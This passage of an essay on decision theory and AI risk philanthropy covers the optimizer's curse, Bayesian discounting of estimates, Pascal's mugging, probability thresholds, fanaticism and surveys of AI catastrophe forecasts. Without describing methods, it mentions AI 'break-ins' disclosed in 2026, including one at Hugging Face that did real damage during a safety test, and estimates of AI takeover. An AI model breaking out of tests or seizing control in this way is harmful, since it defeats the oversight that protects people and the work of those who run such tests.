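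A donor who relied on published arguments in 2012 would also have missed some of the Singularity Institute's replies to criticism. Before Karnofsky published his criticism of the Institute that year, he showed a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were generally either correct, or incorrect but ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

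The imbalance has probably shrunk since then. Thorstad has published a long series of criticisms, and Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize have a financial interest in reassuring people. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are also harder to attribute to selection by people who fear AI, because the companies were reporting their own products' failures.

### The optimizer's curse

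Even if nobody selects the arguments and every estimate is unbiased, a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in their decision analysis paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a donor estimates the value of several projects, and each estimate is the project's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The project with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because its error was positive.

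The estimate for the chosen project is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is really best. On average, the estimate for the best project equals its true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the chosen project. So on average, the donor's estimate for the chosen project is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change which project ranks first.

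The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are. The table shows it in standard deviations (the typical size of an error), assuming that all the projects are equally good and that the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve.

| Number of projects | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
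| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If ten projects are each worth 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the best-looking project will seem to be worth about 177.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and the donor had no reason to favour any project beforehand, the best-looking project is still the right choice, though it will do less good than the donor expects. The curse can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose all ten projects are worth nothing, nine of the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth has errors with a standard deviation of 10. The tenth project will come top about 44% of the time, and when it does, it will seem to be worth about 9 on average.

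Kruel's complaint about weak evidence is a strong one here. Estimates of the value of work on AI risk can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so this work could rank first among causes just because the errors are so large. If it does rank first, a donor should discount its estimated lead over the other causes.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of how valuable such options usually are. Karnofsky proposed the same for charities in a 2011 essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the formula is:

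adjusted estimate = (estimate × prior variance + prior mean × error variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the projects' true values differ, and the error variance measures how unreliable the estimate is. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result is to the prior mean.

Suppose the average project achieves nothing, so the prior mean is 0. A speculative project has an estimate of 100, with an error variance nine times the prior variance. Its adjusted estimate is 100 × 1/(1 + 9), or 10. A well-studied project has an estimate of 20, but its error variance is a quarter of the prior variance, so its adjusted estimate is 20 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 16. The donor should choose the well-studied project, although its original estimate was a fifth as large.

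The adjustment is even more severe if bigger claims have bigger errors. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate's error has a standard deviation equal to the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 then becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a larger estimate makes a project less attractive. A donor could therefore turn down Pascal's mugger without ignoring small probabilities.

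*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a later LessWrong post, replied to this argument. One difficulty is that dividing the estimated value by ten makes little difference when the stakes are large enough. In the example based on Kruel's figures, research with a one-in-a-million chance of success was worth 4,200 lives on average, and a tenth of that is still 420. The value becomes negligible only if the likely error grows with the size of the claim.

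The adjustment also depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives a project only about a 1 in 10²³ chance of being worth more than 10. Someone with that prior could hardly ever accept that one project was a hundred times as good as a typical one. Yet some projects have been that good, such as the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

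Now suppose that 99% of projects are worth 1 and the other 1% are worth 1,000. If a donor finds evidence that is ten times as likely for a high-value project as for an ordinary one, the probability that the project is high-value rises from 1% to about 9%, and its expected value rises from about 11 to about 93. The donor is right not to take a claim that the project is worth 1,000 literally, but its expected value is still far higher than the value of a typical project. Nobody knows how common such exceptional projects are among attempts to prevent AI catastrophe. A sceptic who uses a normal prior assumes that they hardly exist, and ought to defend that assumption.

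The alternatives need adjusting as well, because estimates for ordinary causes are also partial sums. An estimate for a malaria charity may count the deaths it prevents but leave out most later effects, such as those on population, economic growth and politics over the next few centuries. If the charity came top of a long list, the optimizer's curse applies to it too. However, researchers can measure how many deaths bed nets prevent, but not how many AI catastrophes a donation prevents. A donor who cares mainly about preventing deaths soon therefore has a fairly reliable estimate for the malaria charity. The reply works best against someone who claims to compare all the effects of both donations.

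### Comparing options directly

Christiano suggests another way to reduce these errors, which is to compare options directly in a unit they share. Suppose Alice and Bob have to choose between two projects that reduce carbon emissions, the first by 120 tonnes and the second by 100. The first is better. But if Alice evaluates the first project and values each tonne at 0.7, while Bob evaluates the second and values each tonne at 1.1, the totals are 84 and 110, and they choose the wrong project.

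Christiano doubted that having one person make both estimates would avoid this problem, because when he estimated the same thing several times without remembering his earlier answers, he tended to get different results. A commenter cited an experiment by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in which one group answered the same trivia questions again after three weeks. Averaging a person's two answers improved accuracy a third as much as averaging the answers of two different people, so some of a person's error must vary from week to week.

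Christiano had often dismissed the advice to ignore an estimate whose margin of error is too large. He came to think it may sometimes be right even for an otherwise ideal reasoner with no biases, if it can't work out everything its beliefs imply. This gives some support to Kruel's fourth premise, that a limited reasoner does better to discount these scenarios.

The advice helps only with some comparisons, though. Work on AI risk and work on engineered pandemics might both prevent human extinction, so a donor choosing between them can leave out the value of the distant future, including estimates of how many people might live in other galaxies, and ask which reduces the risk of extinction more. A donor choosing between AI risk and malaria can't leave it out, because the value of AI risk work depends much more on the value of the future than the value of malaria work does.

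### Do opposite scenarios cancel out?

Some people think the outcomes left out of a calculation can be ignored because, for every far-fetched story in which an action saves the world, there is another in which it destroys the world, and the two cancel out. This is sensible for trivial acts. Wearing a green hat tomorrow might set off a chain of events that prevents a war, but it is just as likely to set off one that causes a war.

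The philosophers Hiller and Hasan use a version of this argument against Pascal's mugging. They call it the "many muggers" response, after the objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods, not just the one Pascal had in mind. They argue that when someone points out a tiny chance of a great reward, we can discount it if there are many unmentioned rewards, just as large and likely, that we might receive by choosing differently.

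A lot hangs on that condition. For a disaster of a given size, the net effect of an action is:

(chance that the action prevents the disaster − chance that it causes it) × size of the disaster

If an action is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent it, its expected effect is zero however large the disaster. But if an action has a three-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people and a two-in-a-million chance of killing them, it saves 8,000 lives on average. With stakes this high, roughly equal chances can still leave a large expected effect. Being unable to tell which chance is larger does not show that they are equal.

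Evidence can easily give two donations different chances of preventing an AI catastrophe. A donation for bed nets might save a child from malaria who grows up to prevent one, but that would take a long series of coincidences. A donation to a researcher who is trying to prevent one would need fewer coincidences to succeed.

That researcher could also make things worse. Kruel worried that safety research might make AGI easier to build, and clumsy warnings might discredit the subject. Suppose a research programme has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one. It reduces the risk by one percentage point, so anyone who counts only the successes will overestimate its benefit threefold. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is instead 4%, the programme does more harm than good.

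The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that this worry is realistic. It did real damage during a test that was meant to measure a danger. Such accidents reduce the expected value of safety testing, but they would eliminate it only if the tests caused as much harm as they prevented.

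## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

In an expected value calculation, a large enough payoff can make up for any nonzero probability, however small. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

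The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the probability that he is telling the truth is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives an unimaginably large number. Yudkowsky was considering a reasoner that uses something like Solomonoff induction, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. A short description can name an enormous number, so a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. De Blanc's theorem relies on the same fact. A person would dismiss the stranger, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to calculate this way would let such threats override everything else, including the fate of the Earth. He would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid the five dollars, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with paying.

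*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value, 100 livres, the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to pay the larger sum.

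The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep whatever promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he values every extra happy day equally. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

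The mugger asks Pascal for the probability that he will keep his promise before he sets the reward, so he can always promise enough to get the wallet. Anyone who knows how Pascal decides can do the same. If Pascal meets one such mugger a day for 60 years, he will lose about 21,900 wallets, and the chance that even one of the muggers keeps his promise is about 1 in 460 billion.

Pascal did better when he doubted the larger sum more than the smaller one, and he could protect himself by always lowering the probability at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, cites an argument for this from the economist Robin Hanson. In a world with a vast number of people, very few can control the fate of all the others, so the probability that someone is one of those few should shrink as the number of people grows. Kosonen notes that this argument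 works less well if the mugger offers to prolong Pascal's own life. Lowering the probability this way can also make a claim impossible to support with evidence. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who gives such claims an extremely low probability would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after watching him perform a miracle.

### Where to draw the line

Threshold discounting, a simpler defence, treats outcomes below some probability as if they could not happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it almost 300 years before the mugging was proposed. He was considering the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite, even though the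 player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. A player who ignores the least likely outcomes counts only a limited number of flips and so values the game at a modest sum.

The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold below which probabilities may be ignored in 1777, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, and his contemporary Condorcet proposed another. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

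| Who | Threshold | Where the number comes from | Value of the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old who feels healthy ignores the chance that he will die within a day | About $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Nobody loses sleep over the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37 | About $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | About $50 |

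Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on the probabilities that sensible people already ignore, but this justifies a threshold only if ignoring them is rational. Monton argued that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death. This is a good reason to avoid certain gambles, but it doesn't favour any particular threshold, and Monton thinks people may choose their own within reason.

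His threshold only just allows Pascal to refuse the mugger. Pascal put the chance that the mugger had magic powers at one in a quadrillion, which is above the threshold. He also doubted that a real magician would keep his word, and only this second doubt brought the combined chance below the threshold. Under every threshold in the table, a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is too large to ignore.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a more theoretical argument in 2014. Decision theory already tells people to ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. Smith argued that no one can be required to be infinitely precise, so for every gamble there must be some small threshold above zero, and people may also ignore outcomes less probable than that. The threshold can differ from one decision to another.

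Smith's principle permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who pays a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game doesn't violate it. Kosonen adds that Smith thought the principle might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which include the mugger's offer. Tolerating small errors in a probability is harmless only when the stakes are moderate. In Pascal's case, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ changes the expected value by 100 happy days.

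### The number of choices in a lifetime

People usually justify following expected value by saying that if you take enough gambles, your average result will probably be close to the average expected value. The LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala used the need for enough gambles to look for a threshold below which probabilities could be ignored. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), Sotala imagines an offer of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives that has a 10⁻²¹ chance of being genuine. Someone who accepted an offer like this every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them paid off would be 99.9999999998%.

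He therefore suggested ignoring an outcome if

probability × number of such choices in a lifetime < 1

For example, if you can make 200 bets that each have a 1% chance of paying off, you should expect to win about two of them, so those bets should count in your decision. But if you can make 333 bets that each have a 1 in 100 trillion chance, you should ignore them, however large the prize.

Sotala admitted that a cutoff of one is probably too high, since it would tell people not to wear seat belts. A lower cutoff would fix that example, but he had no principled way to choose one. A commenter claimed he could make a lot of money selling "Inverse Lottery" tickets to people who followed the rule. Of 10,000 players, 9,999 would receive $1 each and one would have to pay $20,000. Each ticket loses the buyer about $1 on average, but someone who follows the rule and will play fewer than 10,000 times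 ignores the chance of losing and counts only the $1 gain.

The rule works even less well for dangers that come only once. If humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction once, the expected number of extinctions is 0.1, so under a cutoff of one we would ignore the risk. Sotala was not writing about such cases, and he complained that people had started using "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about low probabilities and high stakes, including arguments about unsafe AI.

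Thinking about a long series of choices can also support the opposite policy. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when they consider the whole series, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. The argument is strong for ordinary gambles, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Sotala's example shows that it weakens when the chance of winning is so small that no feasible number of gambles would include a win.

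### When small risks add up

Suppose someone offers you a cent to take a one-in-a-million risk of death. With Buffon's threshold, you ignore the risk and take the cent. If you accept this offer a million times, you earn $10,000 but have a 63% chance of dying before you finish. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised this kind of objection to Smith in 2016. He showed that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency principle Smith also accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

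Smith and Monton replied that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. This answers the million-cents case, because the combined 63% chance of death is too large to ignore. It also explains why wearing a seat belt makes sense. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wearing one is part of reducing an overall risk, and that this doesn't justify every sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. But the reply needs a rule for which choices to judge together, and one person's small risks may have to be judged together with other people's.

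Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with its own operator and an independent 1 in 100,000 chance. If every operator fires, the chance that all of them miss is about 0.005%. If every operator ignores their own chance because it falls below Buffon's threshold, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

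The operators could ask instead whether the whole group has a good chance of success. By that test, each of them should fire, but someone who had the only system, with the same 1 in 100,000 chance, should not. Whether a person should fire would then depend on what strangers do elsewhere, even though firing raises the chance of a hit far more when nobody else fires. Donors and researchers working on a shared danger face the same difficulty, because most of them have only a tiny chance of making the difference themselves.

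### One catastrophe or ten thousand

Whether an outcome falls below a threshold also depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, and someone divides it into 10,000 equally likely variants by listing ten possible builders, ten places, ten weapons and ten dates. Each variant has a probability of 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Under Buffon's threshold, we may ignore every variant, and therefore the whole catastrophe, which we would have taken seriously if nobody had made the list.

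This is the conjunction problem again, since every added detail makes a variant less probable. Adding detail does no harm without a threshold, because the variants' probabilities add up to 1% and their expected losses add up to the expected loss from the catastrophe. A threshold sets each of those losses to zero before they are added, so a critic could dismiss any danger by asking for more details. An advocate could instead combine unrelated disasters until "something terrible happens" is probable enough to count.

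In other cases, the possibilities are already divided into very improbable outcomes. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, but one of them always occurs. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which you win a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the top prize is $20,000, you can lose at most $1 and will win almost $10,000 on average. Yet each result has a probability of 1 in 20,002, so Buffon's threshold would exclude them all.

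One of several repairs Kosonen tests is to count outcomes as the same if the person has no preference between them. The 10,000 variants then become a single 1% catastrophe if they are all equally bad, but variants that kill even slightly different numbers of people still count separately. This repair doesn't help in Pruss's game, where every outcome is worth a different amount. Lowering the threshold would solve the problem in that game, but not in every case. If a perfectly sharp dart could land on any point of a board and each point had a different value, every outcome would have a probability of zero.

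Ignoring improbable outcomes also makes a free lottery ticket worthless, although the ticket can only help you. Kosonen considers using the ignored outcomes to break ties, so that a free ticket is better than no ticket. She argues that this doesn't go far enough, using a choice between A and B with an artificially high threshold of 3%.

| Chance | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $10 | $10 |
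| 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 49% | $0 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is sometimes $90 better. But A has only a 1% chance of paying $100 and B only a 2% chance, so the rule ignores both. That leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing, worth about $5.05 once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. It leaves B with an even chance of $10 or nothing, worth $5.00. The rule therefore ranks A above B, since it considers the ignored $100 only to break ties.

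Another fix is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but states can be divided as finely as outcomes. Kosonen found that the versions she examined either rank plainly worse options above better ones or allow circular preferences.

The most promising repair is what she calls tail discounting. You rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignore a small slice of probability at each end. The result no longer depends on how finely anyone divides the outcomes. If each slice is 1 in 10,000, you ignore the worst 100 of the 10,000 catastrophes, so the 1% danger becomes 0.99%. In Pruss's game, you ignore only a few of the highest and lowest prizes.

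But tail discounting still allows other people to exploit you. Suppose you ignore the best and worst 1% of possibilities, and you hold a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. If it wins, a dealer will offer to swap the $10 for a 5% chance of $1,000. You would accept, because 5% is above your threshold. Before the draw, though, the swap would leave you with a 0.5% chance of $1,000, which you ignore, so you would rather keep the 10% chance of $10. If the dealer asks for 50 cents to cancel his offer, you will pay him. You could have got the same result for free by declining the swap.

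You could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but you would then have to refuse a 5% chance of $1,000 in favour of $10 just because you had earlier thought of that chance as part of a longer gamble. Kosonen shows that a rule of ignoring whatever you know to be false has the same weakness, so it doesn't help to say that Pascal knows the mugger is lying. You may know that you haven't guessed all seven numbers in a lottery, but you will stop knowing it if you learn that five of them are right.

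### The devil at the deathbed

The problems with thresholds may be a reason to accept what the expected value calculation recommends. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than any certain modest good. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard fanaticism is to avoid. In a case of theirs that Kosonen retells, you have one year left to live. The devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, you have given up a certain year for a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you soon die.

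You can respond in three ways. You can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You can refuse one of them, which they call timidity. Refusing means that at some point no payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or you can say that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first. This view rejects transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

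Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is a timid view, but it doesn't help much here. Someone with Monton's threshold would accept about 35,000 trades before stopping, giving up a guaranteed year for roughly a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a much larger payoff. Even Buffon's threshold would allow about 9,200 trades, leaving a chance of about 1 in 10,000. At probabilities just above any threshold, a large enough payoff still outweighs everything else.

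The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism with arguments about parts of the universe that our choices can't affect. Kosonen sets out a closely related argument, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose you can either save one life for certain (the safe option) or take a 24% chance of saving five (the risky option). Whatever you do, between zero and four people will survive on a distant planet, and the risky option succeeds if and only if nobody survives there.

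| Chance | Survivors on the planet | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 19% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 19% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 19% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 19% | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The two options give the same chances of two, three or four survivors in total. But the risky option gives a 24% chance of five survivors and a 19% chance of one, and the safe option reverses these chances. The risky option is therefore better, even for someone who dislikes risk. If events on a planet you can't affect should make no difference to your choice, the risky option must also be better without the planet. The same argument works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving slightly more than a million people, or for any smaller chance, if the number of survivors on the planet can take enough different values.

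Wilkinson's own version uses distant events that are independent of the choice. It assumes that if nothing you could learn about the rest of the universe would make you prefer the risky option, you should not prefer it now. It also assumes that known facts about distant places don't affect which option is better here.

These assumptions are plausible, but Kosonen reports a serious difficulty, which she credits to the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell. A fanatic values the St. Petersburg game, with happy lives as prizes, above every prize it could award. An improved version that always adds one life to the prize is obviously better than the original. Yet whatever prize the improved version awards, the fanatic would rather swap it for a new turn at the original. So if fanaticism is true, one of the assumptions used to defend it must be false. Fanatics can also be exploited, since they would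 pay $50 now to prevent themselves from paying $100 for such a swap later.

Someone could limit the assumptions to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but it is hard to see why distant events would be irrelevant only to those gambles. Fanaticism also has alarming practical consequences. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would require us to spend all our efforts pursuing tiny chances of infinite value, because nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. Even people who accept the abstract argument for fanaticism may therefore doubt that anyone should act on it.

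### A ceiling on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to bound the utility function, as de Blanc suggested. If nothing is worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer has an expected value of at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹², or 0.0001 of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. Bounded utility is also the orthodox view in decision theory, since the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply it. Merely giving small probabilities less weight doesn't stop the mugger, because he can offer more happy days. If a probability p counts as p², a rule the philosopher Lara Buchak discusses, his 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10⁻³², and he has to offer more than 10³² happy days.

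A ceiling on value fits money fairly well, because a second billion dollars adds little to the first, but it fits lives badly. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units, and each further billion lives saved closes half of the remaining gap. Saving 10 billion lives is then worth 99.9 units, and a 99% chance of saving any larger number is worth less than 99. The ceiling therefore implies that saving 10 billion people for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving a trillion.

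Kosonen describes other odd results. In one example, a coin toss creates a great many happy lives if it lands heads and gives one person a headache if it lands tails. If those lives bring total value close enough to the ceiling, you should refuse to add one more headache to tails in exchange for any number of further happy lives on heads. The value of helping people now can also depend on how well humanity's distant past went, because a good past uses up most of the available value.

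Bounded utility puts a ceiling on how much any outcome can count, but the height of that ceiling is as hard to justify as a probability threshold. With a ceiling of 10²⁰ happy days, Pascal still pays the mugger. If the ceiling is only the value of the 8 billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction is still an expected loss of 80 million lives. Bounded utility can therefore weaken arguments that depend on the size of the distant future, but it gives no reason to neglect a danger to everyone alive.

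### A cutoff that saves effort

None of these arguments for a threshold depends on the time and effort that thinking takes. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* comes closer. It suggests that our evidence is often too coarse to determine a very small probability, which can justify rounding it down to zero. A limited reasoner may well be unable to tell 10⁻¹² from 10⁻²⁰. But if both are equally likely to be right, their average is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and treating that as zero is safe only when the stakes are low enough. Coarse evidence is a reason to distrust the estimate, but someone still has to work out whether to raise or lower it.

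Jeffrey Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story to answer that question. Pascal's friend Arnauld asks him to plan for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, for an average of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is a guess. Each mugger offers a payoff that looks worth 1.5 wallets by that estimate. When Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth only 0.75 wallets on average, so he should plan to refuse it. When he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much to make the offer look equally good. That offer is really worth more than 7,500 wallets on average, so he should plan to accept it.

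He should therefore lower his trust in a mugger who looks honest and raise it in one who looks dishonest. Arnauld adds that even balanced errors can make tiny probabilities look too high on average. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and people are equally likely to say 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴, their average answer is almost four times too high. This supports reducing many estimates of tiny chances, as Karnofsky's adjustment does, but always by a finite factor. A large enough promised payoff would still outweigh the reduction, so allowing for errors never produces a fixed threshold below which probabilities may be ignored.

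Limited time for analysis can justify ignoring probabilities below some cutoff, as long as the stakes are also limited. Suppose an analyst could otherwise save a hundredth of a life per day, and nothing is worth more than the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. A day spent on an outcome with probability p can save at most p × 8 billion lives on average, so it is better spent elsewhere if p is below about 1 in 800 billion. If the analyst has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to prevent the outcome that day, the cutoff rises to about 1 in 800 million. For an outcome that threatens one person, the cutoff is 1% even if the analyst is certain to find a remedy.

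This cutoff is a rule for saving effort and does not imply that improbable outcomes have no value. Someone who follows it can still accept a free lottery ticket, because accepting takes no thought. The cutoff applies to the total probability of everything an investigation would cover, so splitting a catastrophe into 10,000 variants makes no difference if one investigation covers them all. The same goes for a million small risks with a common cause. The analyst should also drop the cutoff when circumstances change, for instance if new evidence makes the outcome more likely or someone finds an easier way to check it. Someone who thinks improbable outcomes are worth nothing has no such reason to reconsider.

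The rule doesn't solve Pascal's mugging for someone who puts no limit on value. If the stakes can be as large as the mugger likes, he can make even a minute's thought about his offer seem worth more than anything else Pascal could do. But Pascal has a separate reason to refuse, because paying one mugger attracts others, who will promise enough to offset whatever low probability he gives them. This reason doesn't apply to a danger like an asteroid, whose size doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks a collision is. People who warn of a danger can exaggerate the stakes, as a mugger does, but anyone can check their claims against independent evidence.

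## How large the risk is judged to be, and how to act on a doubtful estimate

Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are above the thresholds below which Buffon, Condorcet and Monton proposed ignoring a risk. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and nobody can check them against past cases. Anyone acting on them needs to know what they measure and which decisions would still make sense if the estimates were badly wrong.

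### What people estimate

A widely quoted figure is 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and set no date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. An expected-value calculation that gives every answer equal weight has to use the mean, which a minority of very worried researchers pulls up.

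In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. In May and June 2026, the institute put similar questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median probability that AI will cause each outcome by 2100.

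| Who | Year | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| About 30 AI experts | 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | 10% | – |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts of 2026 gave a slightly lower probability than those of 2022, though the two groups are different and the earlier one was small. These figures therefore don't show experts becoming more alarmed. The assumed speed of progress changed the probability fivefold. Since most forecasters have underestimated recent progress, the rapid scenario deserves more weight now than it would have seemed to in 2022.

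The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a disaster much smaller than extinction, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance of this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, respondents judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Readers therefore can't infer much about extinction from an estimate of the chance of "catastrophe" unless it comes with a definition.

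The highest estimates come from individuals and from groups that chose to take part. At a public event at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40% to 60% range for a question close to the one in the 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of human extinction from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives roughly even odds of an AI takeover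 if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects people to do better than that, so his 50% is not an unconditional forecast.

Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds almost no evidence about the danger. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably repeat what people have written. More expensive models gave higher figures, but nobody knows whether a better understanding of the danger explains this. Human forecasters may repeat one another's estimates too. Participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

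All the long-run medians are well above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the highest of the three, but estimates for shorter periods can fall below it. The superforecasters of 2022 put the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million by 2030, which is below the threshold, and at 3 in 10,000 by 2050, which is above it. Their estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages only about 1 in 20,000 per year, so someone who applied the threshold to each year separately could ignore the danger every year until it happened.

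### How much one decision can change

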